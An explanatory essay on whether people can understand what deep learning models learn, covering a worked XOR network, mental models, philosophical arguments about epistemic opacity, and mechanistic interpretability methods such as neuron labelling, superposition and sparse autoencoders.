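# Can people understand what a deep learning model has learned?

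## What a deep learning model learns, and what it would mean to understand it

In deep learning, engineers make a computer program by choosing a general form of calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, supplying examples, and letting an automatic procedure adjust the numbers until the program gives the right outputs. They do not write the rules that the program follows. The form of calculation is called a neural network because it loosely resembles brain cells, and the finished program is called a model. Such models recognise faces, translate, forecast weather, and write text and software.

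Nobody wrote down the rules a deep learning model follows, so we have to ask what it learned and whether a person can know it. When a bank's program refuses a loan under a rule that a programmer wrote, someone can look up the rule. When a neural network refuses the loan, the decision is the result of arithmetic, and the programmer may know no better than the applicant which regularity in past loans produced it. Answering these questions requires terms for describing both the network and the person studying it.

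### Weights, layers and activations

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. A photograph goes in as the brightness of its pixels, and a sentence goes in as a list of codes for its words or pieces of words, called tokens. The network is made of layers, each of which takes the list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list. To get one entry of the new list, the layer multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. It then applies a simple fixed rule to the result, such as replacing any negative number with zero. The unit that computes one entry is a neuron, and the number it produces for a given input is its activation.

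Weights and biases together make up the network's parameters. They stay put once training is over, while the activations change with every input.

Training sets the parameters. Engineers start with more or less random values, run examples through the network, and compute a score, called the loss, that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. They then use calculus to find each parameter's slope, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. They move every parameter a small step in the direction that should reduce the loss, then repeat with more examples. This procedure is called gradient descent, and nearly all deep learning uses some version of it.

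### A network with nine parameters

A standard textbook example is small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and it should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this "exclusive or". The whole network fits on a line:

y = w·max(Wx + b, 0) + c

Here x is the pair of inputs, W is a two-by-two grid of weights, and b is a pair of biases. The max replaces negative entries with zero. The result is a pair of activations, the network's "hidden" layer, which is neither input nor output. The last step multiplies each activation by its weight in w, then adds the two products and a final bias c. Let every entry of W be 1, and let b = (0, −1), w = (1, −2) and c = 0. The network then computes the following for the four possible inputs.

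| Inputs | Wx + b | Hidden activations | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

A person can see how this network works. One hidden neuron's activation equals the number of inputs that are on. The other stays at zero unless both are on. The output is the number of inputs that are on, minus two when both are on. In the top row, the zeroing step changes a −1 to 0, which keeps the output from being 2. Without this step, the network could compute only a weighted sum plus a constant, which can't produce the right outputs. For any such sum, the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0), but here those totals have to be 0 and 2.

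Gradient descent can find such numbers on its own. Suppose the last weight in w had started at −1 instead of −2, and every other parameter already had its final value. The input (1, 1) would then give 1 where it should give 0, a squared error of 1. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is 2, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weight from −1 to −1.2, and the output falls to 0.8. The next step brings the output to 0.64, and after twenty steps it is about 0.01. The other three inputs don't change this weight, because the activation it multiplies is zero for all of them. Real training changes all the parameters at once, which is messier. The procedure uses only errors and slopes, and the phrase "exactly one" appears nowhere in it.

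So every number is visible before and after training, but the numbers don't determine what they represent. If the inputs are the two switches on a staircase and the output is the lamp, the network describes stair lighting. If the inputs are two jurors' votes, an output of 1 marks a disagreement. If they are binary digits, the output is the last binary digit of their sum. If an output of 1 means "no", the same nine numbers test whether the inputs match. W and b are the same in every case. People supply the meaning when they decide what goes in and how to read what comes out. Someone who found only the formula could compute all four outputs without knowing which of these uses it was meant for.

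### From nine parameters to trillions

The small network also gives an example of abstraction. Its hidden layer produces the same pair, (1, 0), whether only the left input is on or only the right one. That pair is a representation, a pattern of activations by which a network encodes something about its input. It encodes how many inputs are on but not which ones. A property that a network encodes in this way is called a feature.

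A network trained on all four of its possible inputs has no new ones to generalise to. A network that sorts photographs has to classify pictures that were not in its training data, and it does well on them only to the extent that the regularities it extracted still hold. The regularities that a network extracts in training and applies to many different inputs are its learned abstractions. Some of them may be concepts, meaning units of knowledge that one person or system can pass to another for use in solving a task. "Exactly one" is a concept by this standard, because a reader who learns it can use it to wire a staircase light.

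Current models are far larger than the example. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a language model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes its successor, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses only 104 billion of them for any one token, because it contains 896 parallel sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to 16 of them. It has 93 layers, according to Moonshot's model card. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active per token, according to *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* (Shivam, 2026).

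All three are open-weight models, so anyone can download their parameters and look at them. Reading Kimi K3's parameters at one per second would take about 89,000 years. A computer can scan them quickly, so the larger problem is that we have no explanation for most of them comparable to "this neuron's activation equals the number of inputs that are on". Philosophers call this epistemic opacity, meaning that a person does not or cannot know the relevant steps of a process.

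### The picture in the observer's head

Psychologists and software designers call a person's inner picture of a system a mental model. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe it as an internal representation that people construct by interacting with the system, shaped by their prior knowledge and expectations. People use it to reason about the system, predict its behaviour and decide what to do. The word "model" can be confusing here, because it now refers both to something in the machine and to something in the person. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) also warns about the similar phrase "user model", which means a computer's model of the user.

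A mental model does not have to match the mechanism. It can be incorrect or incomplete, according to *Mental models*, course notes from the University of California, Irvine. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023), a research agenda for making language models easier to understand, separates a functional mental model, which covers what a system is for and how to use it, from a structural one, which covers how and why it works. Knowing that flipping either switch changes the stair lamp is a functional model, while knowing about the counting neuron and its neighbour is a structural one. The functional model is enough to use the lamp, but the structural model is useful when something breaks. The UC Irvine notes add that a structural model is difficult to acquire through use alone.

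A person's picture of an AI system can be good enough for months and then prove wrong when it matters. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer working with a coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits files. Programmers use a list called .gitignore to name files that their version-control software should leave out of the shared record, often because the files contain passwords. A programmer who wrongly believes that the agent cannot read those files may unintentionally send secrets to an outside company, and nothing in ordinary use would have corrected the belief.

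*AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* asks that a person's mental model of a network be accurate and complete. That is reasonable for a network of nine parameters, but no one person can have a complete mental model of one with 2.8 trillion, so the standard has to be accuracy about whatever the person needs the mental model for. Researchers can't inspect a mental model directly, so they draw it out with interviews, prediction exercises or sketches. Sanchez and colleagues point out that these methods rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes their results hard to compare. A claim that people understand a deep learning model therefore means little unless it includes what they were able to do.

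### Four tests of understanding

The most obvious test of whether people understand a model is whether they can predict its output for a given input. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) list as one sign of a successful explanation that the user can predict the system's behaviour on cases it gets wrong as well as on cases it gets right. The wrong cases matter because someone who knows the right answers can predict an accurate model very well while knowing nothing about it.

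The observer may also have to explain an output by identifying what in the input and the model caused it. Mueller and colleagues ask that users be able to account for the system's errors and tell other people how it works. The explanation has to be true of the model, so a plausible story about how a sensible person would have reached the same answer does not count.

It is more demanding to change the model so that it behaves differently in the intended way and otherwise stays the same. Finally, an observer can show understanding by using the learned concept, without the model, to solve a problem the model would have solved.

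A person can have one of these abilities without the others, even with the staircase network. A rival network could have one hidden neuron that is active when only the left input is on, a second that is active when only the right input is on, and an output that adds them. It gives the same answers as the original on the four inputs in the table, so someone who mistakes the original for the rival design will still predict those answers perfectly. But suppose they are asked to make the original respond to the left input alone. They will change the second neuron's output weight from −2 to 0, because they think that neuron detects the right input. This would work in the rival design, but in the actual network it turns the output into a count of the inputs that are on (0, 1, 1, 2). Their explanations of the network were wrong too. They could not have discovered this from the inputs and outputs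 in the table, but they could have from the hidden activations, because the second neuron stays at zero when only the right input is on, while a detector for that input would be active. Their predictions can also fail on inputs outside the table. For the inputs (0.5, 0.5), the actual network gives 1 and the rival gives 0.

A clerk could also do the arithmetic for every row and trace each output back to the weights behind it without noticing that the rule is "exactly one". A child playing with the stair switches may learn that rule in a minute without knowing what a hidden layer is.

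Experimental evidence shows a similar gap, though less clearly. Mueller and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Todd Kulesza and colleagues in which people used a music recommender and could correct its reasoning through feedback on features such as tempo, popularity and artist similarity. Some participants first received richer explanations, including how the recommender worked as a whole. They quickly built sound mental models, which the others failed to do over five days. Yet they were no better at correcting the recommender, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the most effective participants may have learned to do so by using it. The participants whose mental models improved the most did still bring the recommender into line with their own taste faster and better. Understanding and skill were therefore related to some degree, but the study is evidence against assuming that a good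 explanation will produce the skill.

### Understanding the model and understanding the world

People often want to understand a model because they hope to learn about what it was trained on, such as proteins, galaxies or disease. But understanding a model is different from understanding its subject. A physicist's equation for a mass bobbing on a spring has one term for friction and another for the frequency of the motion, and she included them because she already had an idea of what slows the mass down. A neural network trained on measurements of the same spring might predict the mass's position just as well, but nobody chose its weights to represent friction or anything else, and its accurate predictions don't explain why the mass slows down.

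Using a model to understand the world takes further work. People have to know what the inputs and outputs stand for, establish what relation between them the network has learned, and use other knowledge to connect that relation to causes. This connection can fail. Suppose a network learns to spot serious lung disease in X-rays partly from a stamp that one hospital ward puts on its films, because that ward takes the sickest patients. Someone who discovers this has learned something important about the model but nothing about lungs. Conversely, a radiologist who knows lungs thoroughly misunderstands the model if she assumes it relies on the same shadows she does.

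Of the four tests, using the concept oneself is most directly tied to the world. A person who learned to diagnose from the stamp would do well on that hospital's films and badly everywhere else.

### Who is doing the understanding

What counts as understandable depends on the observer. Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, call a system interpretable if a user can study and understand how it maps inputs to outputs mathematically. They call it comprehensible if it gives words or images along with its answer that let users work out, from their own knowledge, how the input and the answer are connected. A system can be comprehensible even if its inner workings are hidden. They compare this with a doctor, who explains a diagnosis to a patient using a few high-level indicators from the tests but can take a colleague through the technical steps from symptoms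 and results to the diagnosis. They argue that the patient's explanation may be better for being incomplete. The paper, a position paper, also offers the opinion that deep neural networks are unlikely to be interpretable by most users, which doesn't rule out that specialists could interpret them.

Developers have the best access. They can inspect the network's internals, run it on any input and alter its weights, and they need to change it without breaking something else. Domain experts, such as radiologists or physicists, know the subject but may know little about networks. They are well placed to notice odd answers, and they have the most to gain from learning a concept from the network that they can use themselves. Lay users, the people who type questions into a chatbot, mostly need to predict when it will go wrong.

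People affected by a decision are in the weakest position to understand the system that made it. A loan applicant may never use the system that refused the loan, and so has no interaction from which to build a mental model. The applicant may also want something that none of the four tests measures. Mueller and colleagues cite the computer scientist Ed Felten's point that a person can understand how an algorithm works and still want to know how its workings are consistent with a legal or moral code.

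Researchers have studied some of these groups more than others. In the studies that Mueller and colleagues reviewed, many participants were college students or workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, and only a few studies distinguished experts from novices.

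## The argument that users cannot inspect what was learned

A person who downloads Kimi K3 has all of its parameters, but several philosophers of science have given reasons to think that this person still doesn't have what the model learned. Put together, their reasons make a short argument:

1. Training produces regularities that nobody specified.
2. Those regularities depend on more parameters than a person can survey.
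3. Nobody gave the parameters a meaning in advance.
4. So having the parameters does not give a person the learned abstraction.

The argument shows only that having a model does not by itself tell users what it learned. They may still be able to find out. Archaeologists who dug up clay tablets in the ancient script Linear B could not read them at first, but the script was later deciphered. People who use the argument often want a stronger conclusion, for instance that no human could ever know what the model learned. Whether the premises support that depends partly on what it means for a process to be opaque.

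### Opaque to whom, and when

The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the ones that matter for judging what the process shows. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A colleague's short simulation program is opaque in the ordinary sense to a physicist who hasn't read it, and she can fix that by spending an afternoon reading it. If a program runs through a quadrillion steps and every step matters, no human could check them all, so the opacity is essential.

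On this definition, opacity is a relation between a process and a person, so a network can be opaque to a user and less so to its developer. The word "all" also makes opacity very common, since failing to know one relevant element is enough. Which elements are relevant depends on what the person wants to know. In 1949 the economist Bill Phillips built a model of the British economy out of tanks and pipes, with water representing money. A student could watch savings drain out of the flow of income without knowing how the valves were made. A software version can be just as clear to someone who knows which variable represents savings, even if they could never follow the machine code. Transparency therefore comes in degrees, and simplifying the computation is only one way to increase it.

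Schliesser (2026), in the blog post *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, calls a process opaque when the person responsible for a decision cannot survey the steps from input to output in a timely manner. By that definition, language models are now opaque to both users and engineers, because neither can follow the steps as an answer appears. He worries that this will make it harder to learn from failures, since engineers usually work backwards from a crash to its cause. But in the comments under the post, he says that opacity is relative to the responsible agent and that he doesn't want to rule out later developments that make the steps easier to audit.

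Humphreys later wrote about "representational opacity" in machine learning. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) takes him to mean that humans build the hardware and choose the architecture, but the computer constructs the details of the internal representations. These representations are implicit, so a person has to infer what they refer to, and they are distributed over many parts of the network. Ratti gives an example from psychiatry. Researchers used to choose which quantities to calculate from each brain scan, such as the thickness of the cortex, and a psychiatrist could say why each one was chosen. When a network constructs its own quantities from the raw image, nobody has a list of them.

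### Regularities that nobody specified

The staircase network can learn "exactly one" although the phrase appears nowhere in its training, so the first premise holds even for a network with only nine parameters. The premise needs qualifying, though, because engineers choose the examples, the loss and the layout of the network, and those choices can determine in advance much of what it learns.

The philosopher Florian Boge divides the resulting ignorance into two kinds. How-opacity is not knowing how training altered the network in response to the data. What-opacity is not knowing what the network learned, meaning which properties of the data its success depends on. Boge considers the two independent because researchers can study one without studying the other. For example, physicists can remove a single quantity, such as a particle's mass, from simulated collision data and check whether a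 network can still identify the collisions they care about. If it can't, they have learned something about what the network was using, but not how training led it to do so.

Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that people can have complete access to the training process and still not understand how a model learns. Unlike meteorologists, who can never measure the atmosphere exactly, machine learning researchers can have the code, the starting weights and every training example, yet they often can't predict what a training run will do. Stein and Raidl compare training to complex systems in nature, in which small differences can grow quickly. They illustrate this with a formula biologists use for population size, in which each generation's value x produces the next one, 4x(1 − x). After ten generations, a starting value of 0.51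 leads to about 0.53, while a starting value of 0.52 leads to about 0.996.

Networks show something similar. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, training worked with one way of drawing the random starting weights but failed to converge with another that differed in a single setting. In another experiment, a change to one training image, too small for a person to see, reversed the network's answers on 16 of 30 test images. Training also involves feedback, because the slope that determines how each weight moves depends on the current values of the other weights, which are moving as well. They conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, since removing its sources would change how networks learn.

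Their evidence about starting weights is mostly about how the weights are drawn rather than their exact values, and they concede that whether it shows sensitivity depends on what counts as a small change. Even if they are entirely right, it wouldn't follow that people can't understand the finished network. The last weight of the staircase network could have started at −1 or at −5, and training would have brought it to about −2 either way. Someone who doesn't know this history can still work out what the network does.

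The computer scientist Anders Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is training-opaque if experts cannot, on inspection, say how its parameters came from its training data. It is inference-opaque if they cannot, on inspection, say why in general it gives the outputs it does for its inputs. A network with two parameters may be training-opaque because nobody recorded the order in which it saw a million examples, yet anyone can see how it computes its answer. Stein and Raidl expect that a better grasp of learning would also help people understand what networks predict. It probably would, but it isn't necessary, and the obstacle for users who want to inspect what a model learned is inference-opacity.

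### More parameters than a person can survey

Søgaard thinks that size is the main cause of inference-opacity. He tests this by starting with a model that people can read and adding one possible cause of opacity at a time. A decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then rules, is easy to follow when it sorts objects by two colours and two shapes. Nobody can follow a tree with a million nested rules, even though each rule is as plain as before. He finds that other possible causes, such as the bend in a neuron's response at zero, do not make a small model unreadable. If he is right, neural networks have no special kind of opacity, and any sufficiently large model would have the same problem. Boge disagrees and regards what-opacity as peculiar to deep learning.

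But size isn't quite enough either, as a larger version of the staircase network shows. Imagine a building with a million switches and one lamp, which should be lit when exactly one switch is on. Three hidden neurons can do this. Each gives every switch a weight of 1, and their biases are 0, −1 and −2. The output adds their activations with weights 1, −2 and 1, and a final bias of 0. If s is the number of switches that are on, the network computes

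y = s − 2·max(s − 1, 0) + max(s − 2, 0)

This is 0 when s is 0, and 1 when s is 1. For any larger s, it is s − 2(s − 1) + (s − 2), which equals 0. A reader who has followed this paragraph understands all 3,000,007 of the network's parameters, because three million of them are the same number.

Training from random starting weights would be very unlikely to produce such a tidy network. It could produce one that does the same job with no two weights alike, and a person couldn't understand that network by reading a printout of its weights. Both networks are the same size, but the first has a short description. So the second premise is about missing descriptions. People can't survey the parameters one by one, and for most large networks nobody has a shorter description to study instead.

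It is hard to know in advance how short an accurate description of what a model has learned can be. Some tasks may depend on thousands of small considerations that follow no simple rule. For those tasks, any summary short enough for a person to remember will leave out things that affect the output. Trimming the network does not bring it close to that size. If engineers could delete 95% of Kimi K3's parameters without harming it, 140 billion would remain.

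The word "distributed" suggests a further obstacle, since the pieces might mean nothing separately. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, examines two ways to understand the word. In one, each unit stands for a broad category, and a specific content is the overlap of the active categories, much as a biologist can place an animal by the broader groups it belongs to. The units would then have meanings, and the only difficulty would be how many there are. Duede objects that this reading assumes that individual units stand for something, which is the point in question.

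On the stronger reading, every weight helps represent every content, so only the function as a whole represents anything. Changing any weight then changes the representation everywhere. Adding one training example, or training again from scratch, changes what each unit contributes. Duede argues that if units work like this, we have no good reason to expect a unit to carry a stable content that someone could read off.

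This would explain why inspection is so hard, but a unit can play a definite part in this network even if it would have played a different one after another training run, just as today's message has a meaning even if the cipher clerk picks a new code every morning. We also have to examine a given network to find out how distributed it is. In the original staircase network, changing the second neuron's output weight affects the answer for only one of the four inputs. Kimi K3 leaves most of its parameters idle for any one token. Duede could reply that inactive units count too, since inactivity can carry information. Even so, the idea that everything depends on everything is a hypothesis about particular networks that audits of their neurons can test.

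Duede concludes that the belief that networks have detailed internal representations of the world lacks support. He argues that opacity prevents anyone from settling the matter directly, and that the indirect arguments in favour fail. He doesn't claim to have shown that networks lack such representations.

### Parameters without assigned meanings

Unlike the friction term in the physicist's spring equation, a network's weights are just numbers that training adjusts, and Boge concludes that they have no content of their own. He also regards talk of a network's internal model of the world as a metaphor, because he thinks models are tools that conscious agents use and doubts that networks are such agents. In his view, the "internal" model does not exist until a scientist constructs one by interpreting the network.

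If that is right, a user who tries to inspect the internal model is looking for something that doesn't exist yet. But scientists still can't construct any interpretation they like. Calling the staircase network's second hidden neuron a detector for the right input is also an interpretation, and the activations show that it is wrong. So something in the network, whatever we call it, makes descriptions of the network true or false, and users can try to inspect that.

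The staircase network also shows that the third premise gives the argument little support by itself. No one has to give the network's hidden neurons a meaning before training, and a person can still find one afterwards. Søgaard makes the same point about other small models. Statisticians routinely use variables that combine several measurements and match nothing anyone measured directly, and people understand them easily when the combination is simple. Missing labels become a serious problem once there are too many unlabelled neurons or variables to examine, so the third premise depends on the second.

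Duede distinguishes two senses of "representation". In the functional sense, it is a pattern of activations that has some identifiable effect on what the network does, while in the relational sense it is a part of a model that corresponds to a part of the world. He thinks it trivially true that networks have representations in the functional sense, which is close to the word's usual meaning in this field. His doubts concern the relational sense. In an ordinary regression equation for house prices, nearly every term corresponds to something real, such as floor area. A highly idealised model might instead treat a flowing liquid as particles hopping between points on a grid. That model can reproduce the overall flow, but the grid is not part of the liquid. Duede thinks deep networks are closer to the idealised models. Their inputs and outputs stand for things in the world, but he sees no good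 reason to assume that the parts in between do.

In one of his cases, from materials science, researchers trained a network to predict how much energy is absorbed or released when a compound forms, given only the elements in it. When they examined the activations, the first layer seemed to group elements much as the periodic table does, and later layers seemed to reflect interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede replies that they had assumed from the start that layers hold concepts and build them into more abstract ones. He is right that resemblance to the periodic table doesn't show that the network uses the grouping to make its predictions. But the resemblance is still some evidence, and an obvious next step is to disturb the grouping and see whether the predictions get worse.

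### Opacity or missing evidence

This argument assumes that opacity is what prevents understanding, which may be wrong when people want to understand the world rather than the model. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it models.

She draws a comparison with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a board, and any coin moves to an empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though the rule allows a coin to stay where it is in a local minority. The model shows how segregation could come about through mild preferences alone. It doesn't matter whether someone runs it on a computer or a tabletop, or in which order the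 coins move. But however well someone understood the software, the model couldn't explain why any real city is segregated until researchers gathered some evidence, years later, that people's preferences do affect where they move.

Sullivan says the same of Deep Patient, a network from Mount Sinai in New York that predicts disease from medical records. Its developers trained it on the records of over 700,000 patients. They tested its predictions for 78 conditions, from diabetes to schizophrenia, on 76,214 patients, and it raised predictive accuracy by 15%. Joel Dudley, one of the developers, said that "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". Sullivan thinks the network already shows that schizophrenia can be predicted from past records. But people can't learn from it why certain entries in a record are associated with the disease, mainly, she argues, because there isn't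 enough evidence that the network has picked up real causes rather than stand-ins for them.

She is right that removing opacity would not be enough, as the stamped X-ray example shows. But the comparison with Schelling also counts against her. Anyone could read his rule, so sociologists knew to study people's preferences about neighbours. Nobody can gather the same sort of evidence about Deep Patient until someone identifies which regularity it found. In such cases what-opacity is one of the causes of link uncertainty. Sullivan partly accepts this, since she grants that a model would offer very little understanding if people knew only its inputs and outputs. She argues that deep networks aren't that opaque, because developers know how they trained them and can check indirectly which inputs matter. The strength of her argument therefore depends on how good those checks are.

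The philosopher Claus Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, takes a position between hers and Boge's. He considers a scientist who trains a network without much knowledge of the subject and gets a correct prediction, and asks whether she now understands why the predicted thing happens. For that, he says, she needs a largely correct explanation, which she accepts with good reason and can use to draw further conclusions. The network does supply an argument of sorts:

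- The input is true of the system.
- The system behaves as the network's function says it does.
- So the output is true of the system.

The problem is the middle step, which includes the entire network as a single unit without specifying any law, cause or mechanism. Beisbart's example is weather forecasting, where a group of 32 networks nearly matched a leading conventional forecast with almost no weather science built in. Programmers write the equations of fluid flow into a conventional forecasting model, so they know it contains laws of nature. The network might turn out to contain something equivalent if someone spelled out its function properly. Boge says the parameters lack such content, whereas Beisbart says it may be there but scientists typically don't know whether it is.

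Users can sometimes find out what a network has learned, at least when people already know most of the answer. Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of bodies in the solar system, then recovered Newton's law of gravitation by searching for a formula that matched the network's internal values. But they had designed the network's connections to represent forces between pairs of bodies, and had built in two of Newton's laws of motion. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". A user who hopes to learn something that nobody knows will have much less knowledge to start from.

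### Nobody has, this user cannot, no human could

People who call a model a black box may mean that nobody has inspected what it learned, that a particular user can't inspect it, or that no human could.

The claim that nobody has inspected what a model learned is about what people have done so far. The premises can't prove it, but they make it likely for any new model, because its builders lack the head start a programmer gets from writing the rules. If a model has trillions of parameters, we can safely assume that nobody has explained most of them, but somebody may well have explained a few.

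The premises give much better support to the claim that a particular user, with particular resources, can't inspect what was learned. A patient deciding today whether to follow a chatbot's advice couldn't work out what regularity produced it, even if she had the model's parameters. Companies often keep the parameters private, but that is secrecy rather than opacity and has a different remedy. For a developer with the parameters, powerful computers and six months, the model's size and missing labels make inspection slow and expensive, but the argument doesn't show that it must fail.

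Essential opacity would mean that no human could inspect what a model has learned, and whether that is true depends largely on what the person has to know. If they have to know every parameter, the claim is true of Kimi K3, since no one lives long enough to read them all. But by that standard many ordinary databases are essentially opaque too, and nobody concludes that their contents are beyond human understanding. If they have to know the learned abstraction, the claim needs support that the premises don't provide. Stein and Raidl's irreducible opacity concerns the course of training rather than the result. Beisbart points out that when people call networks opaque, they usually mean opaque to humans without help, and a person with a computer can do much more. He doubts that using a computer in this way counts as the person's own understanding, and prefers to credit it to the person and the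 machine together. That objection is fair while the computer does all the inferring, but it doesn't apply if the computer helps someone find a description that they can afterwards use without it.

To show that no human could know what a network learned, the argument would also need the premise that every description short enough for a person to understand is too inaccurate for what they want to do. None of these philosophers has shown this for deep networks in general, and it is false for the building with a million switches.

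## Whether the parts inside a network can be named

People can understand what a large network has learned only if someone can describe it briefly enough to follow and accurately enough to use. Most researchers who attempt this start with one part of the network and try to say in a few words what its activation stands for. In the staircase network, for example, the second neuron is active only when both inputs are on. This field is called mechanistic interpretability, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour.

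### Labelling neurons

The oldest way to name a neuron is to find out what activates it. Researchers run a large collection of images through a vision network, record the neuron's activation for each one, and label the neuron with what the highest-scoring images have in common. For a language model, they do the same with passages of text. This is easy for some neurons. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* describes vision neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle, and circuits that detect a car by combining features for windows, a car body and wheels.

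A label can fit the images that activate a neuron most strongly and still be wrong, so researchers also have to test whether it predicts the activation on new inputs. They can then change the activation by hand and check that the output changes as the label suggests. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron labelled "blue". The label is right if the activation is high at that word and close to zero elsewhere, and if changing the activation makes the model write more or less about blue things.

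Researchers could not find a single label for one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, because the images that activated it most were cat faces and the fronts of cars. They called such neurons polysemantic, meaning that they respond to inputs that seem unrelated to people. This neuron's activation alone doesn't show whether a picture contains a cat or a car. If most neurons are like this, someone could have an accurate list of what activates every neuron and still struggle to say what the network has detected.

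### More features than neurons

For several years the leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. If every feature needed its own neuron, a layer with 1,000 neurons could encode at most 1,000 features, but it can encode many more by using combinations of neurons.

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an introduction for lay readers, illustrates this with two neurons and five concepts. The two activations are treated as coordinates on a sheet of paper, and each concept has an arrow of length 1 from the centre, with the arrows spaced 72 degrees apart. To encode "dog", the network sets the activations to the coordinates of the dog arrow's tip. To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching coordinate of that concept's arrow and adds the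 results. If only "dog" is present, it scores 1, the two neighbouring concepts score about 0.31, and the other two score about −0.81. A later neuron that ignores scores below 0.5 will therefore detect only "dog".

The scheme fails when certain concepts occur together. Suppose the arrow for "apple" lies between those for "dog" and "heart", and a picture contains a dog and a heart. Adding their arrows gives "dog" and "heart" scores of only 0.19 each, while "apple" scores 0.62, so the network detects an apple that isn't there. Superposition therefore works well only if most features are absent most of the time, which is plausible for features such as lithium and Alcatraz. Features also interfere less in larger layers, which have room for many more arrows that are nearly at right angles.

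The neurons in this example are polysemantic. If the dog arrow points along the first neuron's axis, that neuron's activation is 1 for "dog" and 0.31 for each of the two neighbouring concepts, which may have nothing to do with dogs.

But a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways this can happen. In the simplest, a layer has two neurons and only two features, but the features' directions lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, so "cat" is (0.7, 0.7) and "car" is (0.7, −0.7). The first neuron responds equally to both, even though the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Barez and colleagues accordingly treat superposition in large language models as an unconfirmed hypothesis.

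### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie along directions that don't match single neurons, researchers need some way to find the directions. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They choose one place in the model, collect its activations on a large amount of text, and train the autoencoder to minimise

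‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here h is the original list of activations, and z is the much longer list of feature strengths that the autoencoder computes from it. D turns z back into activations by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding the results. The first term is the squared error of this reconstruction. The second is the sum of the sizes of all the strengths, multiplied by λ, which researchers set higher to penalise long descriptions more heavily.

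For example, if the activations are (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder could use 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, or 5 of the third alone. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. The autoencoder also tends to understate how strongly a feature is present, because a strength of 4.95 gives a slightly lower total of reconstruction error and penalty than 5. Some newer versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.

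The observer now has a list of unnamed features. Researchers label each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most, as they did with neurons, or have a language model do it. For example, one feature on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues such features, raises the scores of the word pieces "liness", "ashore", "robe", "cleaner", "clean", "slate" and "linen", and lowers those of "yip" and "CVE". Cleanliness is a reasonable guess, and washing would explain "ashore", as in "washed ashore", but "robe" fits less well. The neuron most closely aligned with this feature accounts for only 0.5% of its direction, so someone examining neurons one at a time would probably have missed it.

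Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reported that Anthropic had used the method to find millions of features in its Claude Sonnet model. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was near features for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors and the film *Vertigo*. Researchers could change the model's answers by turning a feature up or down, which is better evidence of what the feature represents than a list of the inputs that activate it. But they wrote that they had no estimate of how many features the model contained and did not know how they would tell if they had found them all. Finding them all might have taken more computing power than training the model.

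The list of parts also depends on the tool used to find them. When researchers retrain the same autoencoder on the same data with different random starting values, often fewer than half of the features reappear, according to Barez and colleagues. A larger autoencoder may split one feature into several. A feature that seems to stand for words starting with S can fail to activate on "short" because a more specific "short" feature activates instead. Two teams could therefore publish different lists of parts for one network, even if both lists reconstruct its activations well. Frequent and clear features are more stable than rare ones, so the lists would overlap, but a label for a rare feature may depend a good deal on the particular training run.

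In a more troubling check, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. These autoencoders scored about as well as those for trained models on common measures, including how well a feature's label predicts when the feature is active. This may be because the regularities were already in the text. The word "bank" produces its own pattern of activations even in a random network, so an autoencoder can find a "bank" feature there. The feature's label would be accurate, but it would not describe anything the network had learned.

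The researchers also found features in trained models that clearly came from learned computation, so the result doesn't make autoencoders useless. But it does mean that a high average score is poor evidence that people have understood what a model learned. To demonstrate that understanding, they need to show that a feature is missing from a random network or that the trained model uses it.

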